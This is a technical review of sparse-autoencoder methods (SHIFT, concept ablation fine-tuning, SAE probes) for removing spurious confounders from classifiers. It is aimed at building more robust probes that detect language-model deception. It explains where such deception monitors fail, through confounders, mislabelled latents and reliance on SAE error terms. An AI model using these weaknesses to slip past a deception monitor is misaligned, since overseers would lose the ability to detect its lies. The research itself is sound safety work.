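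In the rows where latents or neurons were chosen with gender labels, Marks and colleagues ablated the 55 units that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced data. They intended these rows as upper bounds, because SHIFT is not allowed to use gender labels. But SHIFT matches the label-based choice of latents in overall accuracy and beats it by 13 points in the worst group, so that choice is not an upper bound. One possible reason is that choosing latents by their effect on gender accuracy ignores whether they also matter for profession, while a person can consider both.

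Ablating neurons (the individual numbers in an activation) worked much worse, even with the help of labels. According to Marks and colleagues, the neurons that contribute most to gender are also useful for profession. They tried to apply SHIFT itself to neurons but gave up because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

The concept bottleneck specifies what the classifier may use, whereas SHIFT removes what it may not. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "clinic", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and obtained a vector for each from the model's activations. They then trained a logistic regression on each biography's similarity to the 20 vectors. Like SHIFT, this method needs no gender labels, but it also needs no SAE. It did well but scored about ten points below retrained SHIFT in overall accuracy and 21 points below it in the worst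 group.

### The second version of the paper

The first version of the paper covers only Pythia-70M. The version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, repeats the experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and adds the control with random latents. The Pythia results that appear in both versions are identical.

| Method on Gemma-2-2B | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
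|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random latents ablated | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Oracle | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

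The final result on Gemma is about as good as on Pythia, but retraining contributes much more to it. Marks and colleagues listed 46 latents on Gemma and judged 43 of them irrelevant, so the ablation removed nearly everything the classifier was known to rely on. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses, calculated with the formula above, fell from 99.6% to 77.5% after the ablation, and retraining then raised it to 97.4%.

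Retraining makes it harder to know what the final classifier relies on. Only three of the inspected latents remained after the ablation, but the retrained classifier could also use any other information in the activations, including latents below the threshold and the SAE's errors, which nobody had inspected. The balanced data showed that the new classifier was not using gender, but a developer without such data would need to rank and inspect its latents again, since retraining could replace one confounder with another.

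The concept bottleneck also looks stronger on Gemma. It beats SHIFT by a wide margin before SHIFT's classifier is retrained and is 4.8 points behind afterwards. The second comparison is fairer because the concept bottleneck also trains a new classifier. Suitable keywords might be harder to list for deception, since a lie need not contain any words about lying.

Marks and colleagues made a few choices on Gemma that affect how far one can generalise from it:

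- Many layers gave equally good accuracy on data like the training set. They used the balanced data to choose layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst, because this left the most room for improvement. The 67.7% is therefore a pessimistic baseline, and another layer might have needed less correction.
- They did not use an SAE on the embeddings, since the one available for Gemma was experimental and had a small dictionary.
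- They left out latents that are active mainly on the special token at the beginning of a text. These can have large effects on the output, but nobody could interpret them, so the researchers neither judged nor ablated them.

That last choice would be risky in a monitor, because a latent that nobody can interpret might still represent a confounder.

The formula for integrated gradients also differs slightly between versions. The first version by Marks and colleagues adds up the ten gradients without dividing by ten. Taken literally, this would make every estimate ten times too large, which would not change the ranking of the latents but would change which ones exceed a fixed threshold. The omission is probably a slip in the written formula, since the later version divides by N and reports the same Pythia results.

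### Deleting gendered words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that the professor-and-nurse task is too easy to show whether SHIFT is useful. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues ablated on Pythia, 10 belong to the SAE on the embeddings. At that point the model has not yet moved information between tokens, so these latents can only respond to individual tokens such as "she". The post reports the results of ablating those 10 latents alone, and then the other 45 alone.

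They also tried a method that does not need an SAE. They deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text.

| Method on Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents ablated | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 latents ablated | 84% | 58.5% |
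| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

Ablating the 10 embedding latents gives nearly the same result as ablating all 55, and a better one than ablating the other 45. Ablating either group alone gives most of the improvement over the original 61.9%. This suggests that the two groups largely carry the same information, with the embedding latents detecting a gendered word and the later latents passing that information on.

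Deleting gendered words and training a probe at layer 1 does as well as SHIFT with retraining, which reached 93.1% overall and 89.0% in the worst group. On another model, the experimenters trained probes on the embeddings averaged over all tokens, which is close to counting words. After they deleted the gendered words, a probe trained on the biased data reached 92.7%, while one trained on the original balanced data reached 89%. These two figures come from a single random seed, but they suggest that the task hardly requires a language model.

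At layer 4, however, which Marks and colleagues used, word deletion gave 86.5%, 6.6 points below retrained SHIFT. A developer with only the biased data would need some way to know that layer 1 was the better choice. Word deletion did worse at layer 4 possibly because the deleted words do not include first names or words such as "mother". By that layer, the model may have used these to infer the person's gender and spread that information to other tokens. If so, SHIFT would have an advantage over word deletion when a confounder depends on context. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a more complete list of words might also remove the difference.

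The post concludes that this dataset, or any similarly simple one, is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. An SAE that had learned only to recognize particular tokens would have been enough to do well. Later studies automated the choice of latents or ablated features during training, in some cases on harder datasets, but the post still describes those settings as fairly artificial.

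### What the result implies for harder tasks

In a reply in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies*, Marks agrees with the main criticism, that someone with the same resources as SHIFT can match its performance on this task. He distinguishes between testing whether the method works as intended and testing whether it beats simpler alternatives. SHIFT could have failed the first test if the ablations had left enough gender information for the classifier to learn the same thing again. The experiment showed that this did not happen, though SHIFT does not beat simpler alternatives on this task.

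Marks thinks SHIFT may have worked here only because ablating those latents amounts to deleting gendered words. If so, it might fail wherever word deletion fails. A supporter of SHIFT could argue that word deletion will obviously fail on some tasks and that there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them too, but Marks doubts the second claim for this reason. He is uncertain, and thinks only experiments on other tasks can settle the question.

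The existing results provide a little evidence that SHIFT can remove a confounder that has no fixed vocabulary. On Pythia, ablating the 45 latents in later layers, and no embedding latents, raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 58.5%. The Gemma experiment used no embedding SAE. But latents in later layers can also be simple word detectors, and some that Marks and colleagues ablated do little more than detect "he" or a female name. Ablating those latents does not show that SHIFT can do this.

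In a later comment, Marks says that the success of word deletion makes him less confident that SHIFT will work on more complicated tasks, though he still thinks the underlying argument is sound. The experiment impressed him because it showed that someone who already knows the confounder can remove it without labelled data that isolate it. The only other technique he knows of that can do this is the concept bottleneck. He never considered the discovery of a spurious correlation to be the impressive part, and he is not sure that interpretability helps with finding one.

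Word deletion also meets that condition, since it needs no gender labels. But it works only when the confounder consists of words someone can list, and several confounders in deception probes don't. In the bracket test from von Klinski and colleagues, whether "(13)" obeys the instruction depends on what the system prompt requires, so deleting brackets from the text would not isolate obedience. The likelihood of a reply can't be reduced to a list of words either. For confounders like these, word deletion is not a serious alternative to SHIFT, and SHIFT's usefulness depends on whether SAE latents represent them clearly enough for a person to find.

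SHIFT may also have an advantage when nobody knows the confounder. Marks and colleagues present it as a way to remove unintended signals without identifying them in advance. For example, if the probe relied on double negatives, a latent for double negatives might appear near the top of the list. Their experiment does not test this, because they knew about gender from the start. A blind test would give the list of latents to people who had not seen how the training set was built.

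### The proposed test on deception

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* proposes a harder test, which is to use SHIFT to build a better deception probe in the setting of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to the post, success would be "conclusive proof" that SHIFT and SAEs are useful in practice. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiment on deception selects principal components instead of SAE latents.

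The calculation itself would be fairly simple. With an SAE at the layer that the original probe reads, a developer could rank the latents by their contributions to the probe's score, without any gradients. If B is the set of latents judged irrelevant, the edited probe's score is

w·x + c − Σ fᵢ(x) (w·vᵢ), summed over the latents i in B

This needs only the stored activations and the SAE. Later latents could still carry information that the model computed from the confounder in earlier layers, so the developer would have to recognise those latents too. The full version of SHIFT would need SAEs at many layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that training SAEs takes a lot of compute up front.

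The choice of training data is a more serious problem. In the professor-and-nurse experiment, profession predicts every training label, just as gender does, so retraining can find profession once gender is ablated. Instruction pairs may not contain a second property like this, because their labels depend only on the instruction. If a developer ablates everything that reflects the instruction, there may be nothing left that relates to deception. SHIFT would then work only if the instruction also creates some intention to deceive that the SAE represents separately. The role-play training set seems more suitable, because its labels depend on whether the reply was honest.

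Judging the latents would also be harder. Most people can tell whether a latent for "she" is relevant to someone's profession, but it is much less obvious whether a latent for role-play, persuasion or refusal is relevant to deception, and the answer depends partly on how deception is defined. A person might also keep a latent that they should ablate. For example, they might label a latent "deception" because its strongest examples are all stories about liars, when it actually detects the topic of lying and is inactive when the model itself lies. A prompt that tells the model to deceive someone would activate this latent, so a probe trained on such prompts could rely on it heavily. To catch the error, a developer would have to check the latent's activations on the model's own lies, which may be hard to obtain.

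SHIFT could improve the original instruction-pair probe only slightly on the test sets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because the probe already does so well there. There is much more room for improvement on the persona data with a shared prompt and on the bracket test, where the same probe does worse than chance. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* says that SHIFT should outperform simpler methods, such as ablating tokens or training ordinary linear probes, ideally by enough to justify using SAEs. For deception, the relevant comparison is the probe from von Klinski and colleagues, which does very well on the persona and bracket tests without an SAE. An edited probe that only matched it would still be useful if a developer could produce it without writing new questions for each confounder.

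## Choosing features to ablate without a human judge

SHIFT requires a person to inspect dozens of latents for each classifier, which is slow when comparing many probes or SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated this step in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Their goal was to measure SAE quality, assuming that a good SAE represents a property such as gender in a few latents that one can ablate without harming anything else. Their experiments also show how well ablation works when no person chooses the latents.

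### Ranking latents and scoring the result

As in the professor-and-nurse experiment, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear probe on biased data and test it on balanced data. For a probe with weights w, they rank each latent i by

Iᵢ = (w·vᵢ) (mean of fᵢ on positive examples − mean of fᵢ on negative examples)

Iᵢ is the latent's average contribution to the probe's score in one class minus its average contribution in the other. A latent that is equally active in both classes gets zero, however large its dot product with w. The sum of Iᵢ over all latents equals the difference between the probe's average scores for the two classes, apart from any difference due to the SAE's error term.

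They have two ways of choosing which latents to ablate:

- **With a language model.** They take the latents with the largest absolute effect on the biased probe, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges which of them are unrelated to the intended property. They ablate those.
- **With labels.** They train a second probe to predict the spurious property and ablate the latents with the largest effect on that probe.

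The score is the share of the gap between the biased probe and an oracle that the ablation closes:

S = (A(ablated) − A(biased)) / (A(oracle) − A(biased))

Each A is an accuracy on the balanced data. A score of 1 means the ablated probe matches the oracle, and a negative score means the ablation made the probe worse. On Pythia-70M, SHIFT raises accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the oracle reaches 93.0%, so the score is 26.6/31.1, or 0.86. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT raises accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and the oracle reaches 95.0%, so the score is 8.3/27.3, or 0.30.

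The automatic test does not retrain the probe after ablation. Retraining brought SHIFT's accuracy on Gemma up to the oracle's, so a low score on the test does not mean the full method would fail.

### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

The table shows accuracies on the balanced data before and after ablation.

| Model and professions | Property to keep | Accuracy on it | Unwanted property | Accuracy on it |
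|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, professor or nurse | profession | 72% → 91% | gender | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia, architect or journalist | profession | 63% → 88% | gender | 86% → 53% |
| Gemma, professor or nurse | gender | 64% → 83% | profession | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma, architect or journalist | gender | 69% → 94% | profession | 80% → 55% |

On Gemma, the probes relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the roles of the two properties, treating profession as spurious and trying to improve gender classification. Each result after ablation also comes from whichever SAE performed best of those they tested, and a developer without balanced data could not have known which one to pick.

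How much the Gemma probes relied on gender depended on the batch size used in training. With large batches, their accuracy on gender was below 55%, so Karvonen and colleagues used smaller batches to get a more even mixture of the two properties. They also kept only pairs of classes for which the biased probe had at least 60% accuracy on both properties. The test therefore measures how well ablation removes a confounder that the experimenters ensured was present, not how often probes pick one up.

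Marks and colleagues used 16 SAEs on Pythia to reach 88%, while Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single SAE on the residual stream at the layer the probe reads. It was a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each activation. Editing a deception probe might then take one SAE instead of dozens, which would make the method more practical for large models. However, both results come from the professor-and-nurse task, on which deleting gendered words works about as well as SHIFT.

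### How good the language model's judgements are

Claude rates how closely a latent relates to each concept in a list, from 0 to 4, based on five passages where the latent is most active and the five tokens it makes most likely to come next. Karvonen and colleagues rated 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where their ratings differed from Claude's. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. This is moderate agreement on two concepts that are much easier to recognise than deception.

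Claude typically erred by missing a relation that existed, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or more as related. If Claude made the same mistake with a deception probe, a developer would ablate latents that carry the deception signal.

In principle, the judge needs only a description of the intended property. However, the list of concepts in the example prompt includes gender, so whoever wrote the prompt already knew the confounder. The experiment does not show that a language model would find a confounder that nobody had named.

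Across SAEs, scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the faster, unfiltered version is a good proxy for the original method. This is reasonable for ranking SAEs, but the correlation would be just as high if the filter lowered every score by the same amount. The correlation also does not show that Claude and a person would ablate the same latents.

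### The variants that need labels for the confounder

Without a filter, the latents have to be ranked using the probe for the spurious property, because the biased probe's top latents include both gender and profession. Training that second probe requires labels that SHIFT was designed to avoid needing. Every professor in the biased data is male and every nurse is female, so a gender probe trained on that data would be the same as the profession probe. The developer needs other data in which gender varies separately from profession.

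Someone with such data could instead use linear erasure or add the examples to the training set, and would not need an SAE.

The label-based version has nevertheless become standard. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included it in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE evaluations, under the name spurious correlation removal (SCR). *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the same procedure, in which a probe trained on the spurious label is used to select the latents. High SCR scores are therefore evidence that an SAE isolates a known property, but they provide little evidence about whether a developer could remove that property without labels for it.

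### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two properties that can be correlated. Karvonen and colleagues also devised Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which works with any dataset whose texts fall into several classes, such as professions. They train one probe per class, find the latents that contribute most to each probe, and ablate one class's latents at a time.

Let A(j) be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A(i,j) its accuracy after ablating the latents chosen for class i. The score is the average loss on the targeted probes minus the average loss on the others:

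TPP = mean of [A(i) − A(i,i)] − mean of [A(j) − A(i,j)] over all pairs with i ≠ j

If ablating the nurse latents lowers the nurse probe from 95% to 70% and the other probes from 95% to 92% on average, the score for that class is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22.

TPP uses labels for every class, so it does not help find an unknown confounder. It could be adapted to check whether an SAE separates deception from role-play, by ablating the role-play latents and seeing whether a deception probe still works. This would need some care because the classes in TPP are mutually exclusive, while a reply can be both deceptive and in character.

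### Why the scores are a poor guide to choosing an SAE

In *SAEBench*, most kinds of SAE had lower SCR scores with larger dictionaries. *SAEBench* suggests that a larger dictionary splits one concept into several narrower latents, so ablating a fixed number of latents removes less of the concept. The Matryoshka SAE, whose training encourages it to learn broad and narrow concepts together, was the exception on Gemma-2-2B. Its advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M.

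Chanin (2026) audited these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using SCR or TPP at all. The table gives his SCR scores for four widely used SAEs, averaged over five runs.

| SAE | 10 latents ablated | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
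| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.128 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.121 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.241 |

None of these ablations closes half of the gap, even though the latents were chosen using labels. The fraction closed is far below SHIFT's 0.86 on Pythia and closer to its 0.30 on Gemma before retraining. Ablating more latents helps up to a point but then often does harm, presumably because it also starts to remove the intended property.

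Chanin also tested SAEs on synthetic activations made from a known set of features. One SAE had the true features as its dictionary, so it was perfect by construction. With 10 latents ablated, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The correlation between SCR and how well an SAE recovered the true features was 0.65 with 10 latents ablated, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500.

This may be because a perfect dictionary has a single latent for a simple spurious property. Ablating ten latents then removes up to nine harmless ones, and ablating 500 is much worse. A person applying SHIFT would stop after the first latent, so the flaw is more in the automatic test than in ablation itself.

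The scores do depend on removing the right directions, though. When Chanin shuffled the directions in a Gemma SAE's dictionary and left the coefficients unchanged, SCR with 10 latents fell from 0.208 to −0.002.

### Ablating latents from a deception probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a published deception probe by ablating automatically selected latents, although it did not try to remove a confounder. The probe is linear and reads layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. The study selected the latents by training a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's score from a small number of them. Ablating latents aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions when it read the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, but almost none when it read the original activations.

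The original activations are the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error term. Suppose a reply scores 10 on the original activations, 3 from the reconstruction and 7 from the error term. Ablating latents that contribute 4 lowers the score on the reconstruction from 3 to −1, which flips the prediction. The same ablation lowers the score on the original activations from 10 to 6, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

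If other deception probes also depend this heavily on the error term, SHIFT without retraining would change them little, however well someone judged the latents. SCR adds the error term back after ablation, so it would give such a probe a score near zero. It would be sensible to measure the error term's share of the probe's score before inspecting latents.

### SAEs trained for a particular subject

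An SAE trained on general text may lack latents for rare concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to fix this by training SAEs further on text about one subject. For the professor-and-nurse task, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from The Pile, then fine-tuned their general Pythia-70M SAEs on it. In a harder version, they also cut the dictionaries to an eighth of their size.

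| SAEs | Worst-group accuracy after ablation | After ablation and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, one-eighth size | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, one-eighth size | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Muhamed and colleagues obtained their main result, the rise from 76.0% to 88.5%, without a person judging the specialised SAEs' latents. They ranked the latents by effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data, tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. The ranking uses gender labels, and choosing the number to ablate uses profession labels.

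The comparison with 76.0% also seems uneven. The accuracies in their rows for full-size general SAEs are all identical to those Marks and colleagues got with human judgement, so they were probably copied. When Marks and colleagues instead used gender labels to choose 55 latents, the worst-group accuracy was 62.9%. Neither figure comes from tuning the number of latents, and such tuning may explain some of the gain.

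The results with small dictionaries are more convincing. The specialised SAEs raise worst-group accuracy by about 30 points in that setting, and retraining does not close the gap. With full-size dictionaries, retraining leaves a gap of half a point. Specialised SAEs thus seem worthwhile mainly when the general SAE lacks latents that the task needs. This could well be true of deception, since ordinary text contains few examples of a language model deceiving its user. Muhamed and colleagues suggest detecting deception as an application but do not test it.

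Because the removal score uses overall accuracy, it can understate differences in the worst group. In this example, the general and specialised SAEs would score 0.86 and 0.91 before retraining, although they differ by 12.5 points in the worst group.

### Removing unwanted directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is meant to prevent the model from learning the confounder, whereas the methods so far edit a classifier after it has learned it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced CAFT in a 2025 workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, by kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), gives a fuller account.

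CAFT starts by finding directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the method replaces each activation x during fine-tuning with

x − VVᵀx

During training, a projection removes the unwanted directions from the activations and blocks the gradients that would teach the model to use them. After training, the model runs without the projection.

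CAFT takes its directions either from SAE latents or from the principal components of the difference in activations between the original model and an ordinarily fine-tuned one. Researchers decide which directions are unwanted by reading examples with high values on them. This requires neither labels for the confounder nor data in which it is absent, an advantage that the label-based tests lack. But it still requires a human judge. kh4dien and colleagues tried automating the interpretation and found that it was not yet as good as a person's.

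They tested CAFT on two tasks in which a spurious cue is present in every training example:

- In the gender task, the model completes a sentence with the pronoun that fits grammatically. In the training data, the correct pronoun always matches the gender stereotype of a profession.
- In the double multiple-choice task, each prompt has two questions on different topics, such as sports and sentiment, with two sets of answers. The model should learn to answer one and ignore the other.

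On test data with the correlation reversed, ordinary fine-tuning failed on the gender task and on most versions of the double multiple-choice task. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

The workshop paper uses only SAE latents and reports that CAFT completely removed the spurious correlation in the gender task. For double multiple choice, the abstract on the conference site gives 12 successes out of 16, but another published copy, listed as Casademunt (2025), gives 10. The fuller account adds principal components, which did worse than SAE latents on both tasks. It also describes a failure when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns. The researchers found it hard to isolate latents for such closely related grammatical concepts. Deception and disobedience might be hard to separate for the same reason.

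The fuller account includes a third task, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also become harmful in unrelated conversations. On this task, principal components worked better than SAE latents, and reduced the harmful behaviour by a factor of 18 in one model and 6 in another. Directions that researchers chose by interpreting them worked better than random or top-ranked ones, which is some evidence that ranking alone cannot replace judgement.

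### Training a probe with directions removed

No published study appears to have trained a deception probe with CAFT. For a linear probe on a frozen model, the method becomes very simple. If w is the probe's weight vector, then

w·(x − VVᵀx) = (w − VVᵀw)·x

so removing the directions from the activations is the same as removing them from the weights. A developer would train the probe on projected activations, project its weights once, and then apply it to ordinary activations at no extra cost. The procedure amounts to linear concept erasure, except that someone identifies the directions by interpreting them instead of estimating them from labels.

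A commenter objected to CAFT that setting a direction to zero is arbitrary, because activations have no natural zero point, and that it could push a model towards the unwanted behaviour. The objection does not apply to a linear probe at the projected layer, because using another constant instead of zero would only change the probe's intercept.

The person who identifies the directions doesn't have to be exactly right. Suppose that deception and the confounder are perfectly correlated in the two-coordinate example, and that the direction chosen for the confounder is off by an angle θ. Ablating that direction leaves one dimension, in which deception has a length of 2 cos θ and the confounder has a length of 4 sin θ. The retrained probe correctly classifies a deceptive reply that lacks the confounder as long as deception has the greater length, which holds for θ up to about 27 degrees.

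Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a confounder such as compliance may occupy many of them, so the retrained probe could rely on directions that nobody removed. kh4dien and colleagues acknowledge this risk for CAFT, and the risk that the model learns a different unwanted solution that nobody anticipated. If the developer projects the directions out at a layer before the one the probe reads, the projection must stay in place when the monitor runs. Otherwise the frozen model would compute the confounder again, and the probe would read activations unlike those it was trained on.

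## Probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents

SHIFT starts with a probe that reads whole activations and then ablates the latents that a person judges irrelevant. A developer can also train a probe on the latents alone, so that it never learns from anything else in the activation. The score of such an SAE probe is

c + Σ βᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over k chosen latents

where fᵢ(x) is the coefficient of latent i, and training sets the weights βᵢ and the constant c. A dense probe has a weight for every number in the activation, which usually means thousands of weights.

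### The case for using only a few latents

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained the appeal of SAE probes in a 2025 post whose results were mostly negative. A dense probe can add up small contributions from many directions, so it has much more room than a probe with five latents to pick up subtle cues that happen to accompany the label. If the SAE represents the intended property in one latent or a small group, the five-latent probe should find those latents and have little capacity left for anything spurious. A person can also read descriptions of the five latents, which isn't possible for the weights of a dense probe.

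This reasoning could fail for several reasons:

- The latents leave out the SAE's error term, which may contain part of the signal.
- The dictionary may have no latent for the property, so the probe has to approximate it with latents for related things.
- A latent may respond to some instances of the property and miss others, whatever its description.
- The confounder may have a latent that is just as clean as the one for the intended property.

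The two-coordinate example illustrates the last problem. Suppose an SAE represents the activations (y, 2s) perfectly with two latents. The deception latent is 2 for deceptive replies and 0 for honest ones. The confounder latent is 4 when the confounder is present and 0 when it is absent. In the source data, the confounder latent averages 3.8 among deceptive replies and 0.2 among honest ones, a difference of 3.6. The deception latent differs by only 2. A developer who keeps only the latent with the largest difference between the classes therefore keeps the confounder latent. The table gives the resulting AUROCs.

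| Relation of s to y in the test data | Dense difference-of-means probe | One latent with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| s = y in 95% of examples (source data) | 0.9975 | 0.95 |
| s independent of y | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| s = −y throughout | 0 | 0 |

The sparse probe is worse than the dense one here, even though the SAE has no errors. Choosing the latent that classifies the source data most accurately would work in this example, but not if deception and the confounder always occurred together. Using few latents helps only if the selection method favours the intended property.

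### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a text message is spam. Most of their experiments use the model Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection from Google DeepMind. They took the activation at the last token of each text and ranked the latents by

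|mean of fᵢ on positive examples − mean of fᵢ on negative examples|

The probes were logistic regressions on the top 16 or 128 latents, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. The competing methods were ordinary logistic regression on the activations, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

If researchers train many SAE probes and report the one with the best test score, luck alone can make SAEs look good. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose a method for each task, as a practitioner would, and compared the test AUROC of the chosen methods with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

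They expected SAE probes to be more useful under difficult conditions, and tried four.

| Condition | What they changed | Average effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped at random | no meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test examples | worse than logistic regression |

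Validation examples would have been misleading for label noise and shifted data, so in those conditions the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. Results for the first three conditions were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, but the researchers did not repeat the shifted-data experiment on that model.

We can learn little about confounders from the first three conditions. Unlike a confounder, randomly flipped labels have no pattern that a probe could learn and carry over to new data. In their experiments, adding latents also improved the probe on nearly every dataset, which is evidence against extreme sparsity. But the test examples were similar to the training data, where a probe can benefit from spurious features as well as genuine ones.

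The shifted datasets are more relevant. Two are deliberately difficult versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Three have test examples in another language, and the other three alter the names of historical figures or replace the figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better on these datasets than the SAE probe. But the shifts do more than break spurious correlations. Translating a sentence, for example, also changes how the intended property appears in the activations, so a probe can fail even if it didn't use a confounder.

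### Pruning latents that look spurious

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations on three shifted tasks where the SAE probe did badly. They took the eight latents with the largest difference between the classes, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a description of each, and had OpenAI's o1 model rank the descriptions by their relevance to the task. Kantamneni and colleagues then trained probes on the top latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If some of the eight were spurious, a probe without them should do better on the shifted data.

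| Task | Change in shifted AUROC when pruning from eight latents to one |
|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain "living room"? (translated into French) | +0.024 |
| Logical entailment (harder examples) | +0.052 |
| Is this historical figure a politician? (altered names or characters) | −0.077 |

In the main text, Kantamneni and colleagues write that the AUROC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, but they almost certainly mean "decreases". They conclude in the next sentence that the task requires all eight latents, and they state in the appendix that pruning failed on it.

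The three changes add up to about zero, so pruning did not help on average. The two gains are also uncertain. Each shifted test set has 300 examples, so if the classes are balanced, the sampling error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03. Comparing two probes on the same examples reduces this error, but a gain of 0.024 could still be partly due to chance.

The test was also easier than building a deception probe in practice, because o1 was told how the test data would differ from the training data and instructed to rank latents lower if that difference made them spurious. A developer would not know in advance how the model's future lies will differ from the probe's training data.

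For the living-room task, Kantamneni and colleagues list all eight latents with the AUROC of each on its own. The descriptions are shortened here.

| o1's rank | Description | AUROC, English | AUROC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | living rooms or parlours | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| 2 | locations, especially indoor spaces, and times | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| 3 | rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.690 | 0.474 |
| 4 | locations within a house | 0.752 | 0.621 |
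| 5 | places and attractions in travel | 0.670 | 0.453 |
| 6 | numbers, dates and measurements | 0.747 | 0.540 |
| 7 | technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.922 | 0.451 |
| 8 | laboratory materials and equipment | 0.732 | 0.648 |

o1's ranking of the first seven latents agrees fairly well with how they performed in French, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Including the latent that o1 ranked last lowers the correlation to 0.17, because that latent had the highest AUROC of all. Its AUROC of 0.648 is only slightly above that of the first latent, but it is too far above 0.5 to be a likely accident. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that either the latent's description is poor or the test set has a spurious property of its own that the latent detects, but a judge who sees only descriptions can't tell which explanation is right.

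The seventh latent is closer to the kind of feature pruning is meant to remove. Its description refers to technical terms, which have nothing to do with living rooms, yet its AUROC is 0.922 in English. In French, it falls below 0.5. A developer with only English data would have seen that the latent had the second-highest score and had no statistical reason to remove it, so the description was useful in this case.

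The main cause of failure was the best latent, whose performance fell from near perfect to 0.640. Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that this latent is most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Removing other latents cannot fix this dependence on language, which the latent's otherwise accurate description omits.

### Finding a confounder with an ordinary probe

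Even if SAE probes don't generalise better, their latents might reveal problems in the training data. On one of the 113 tasks, distinguishing human text from ChatGPT text, a single latent that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. In three news datasets, one latent that apparently tracked text length separated the classes with AUROCs of 0.988 to 0.991.

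They then checked whether an ordinary probe could have revealed the punctuation problem. They ran the logistic regression probe for ChatGPT text on 2.8 million tokens from The Pile and found that most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation. This method needs no SAE, and a developer could easily apply it to a deception probe by running the probe over ordinary text and checking which tokens score highest.

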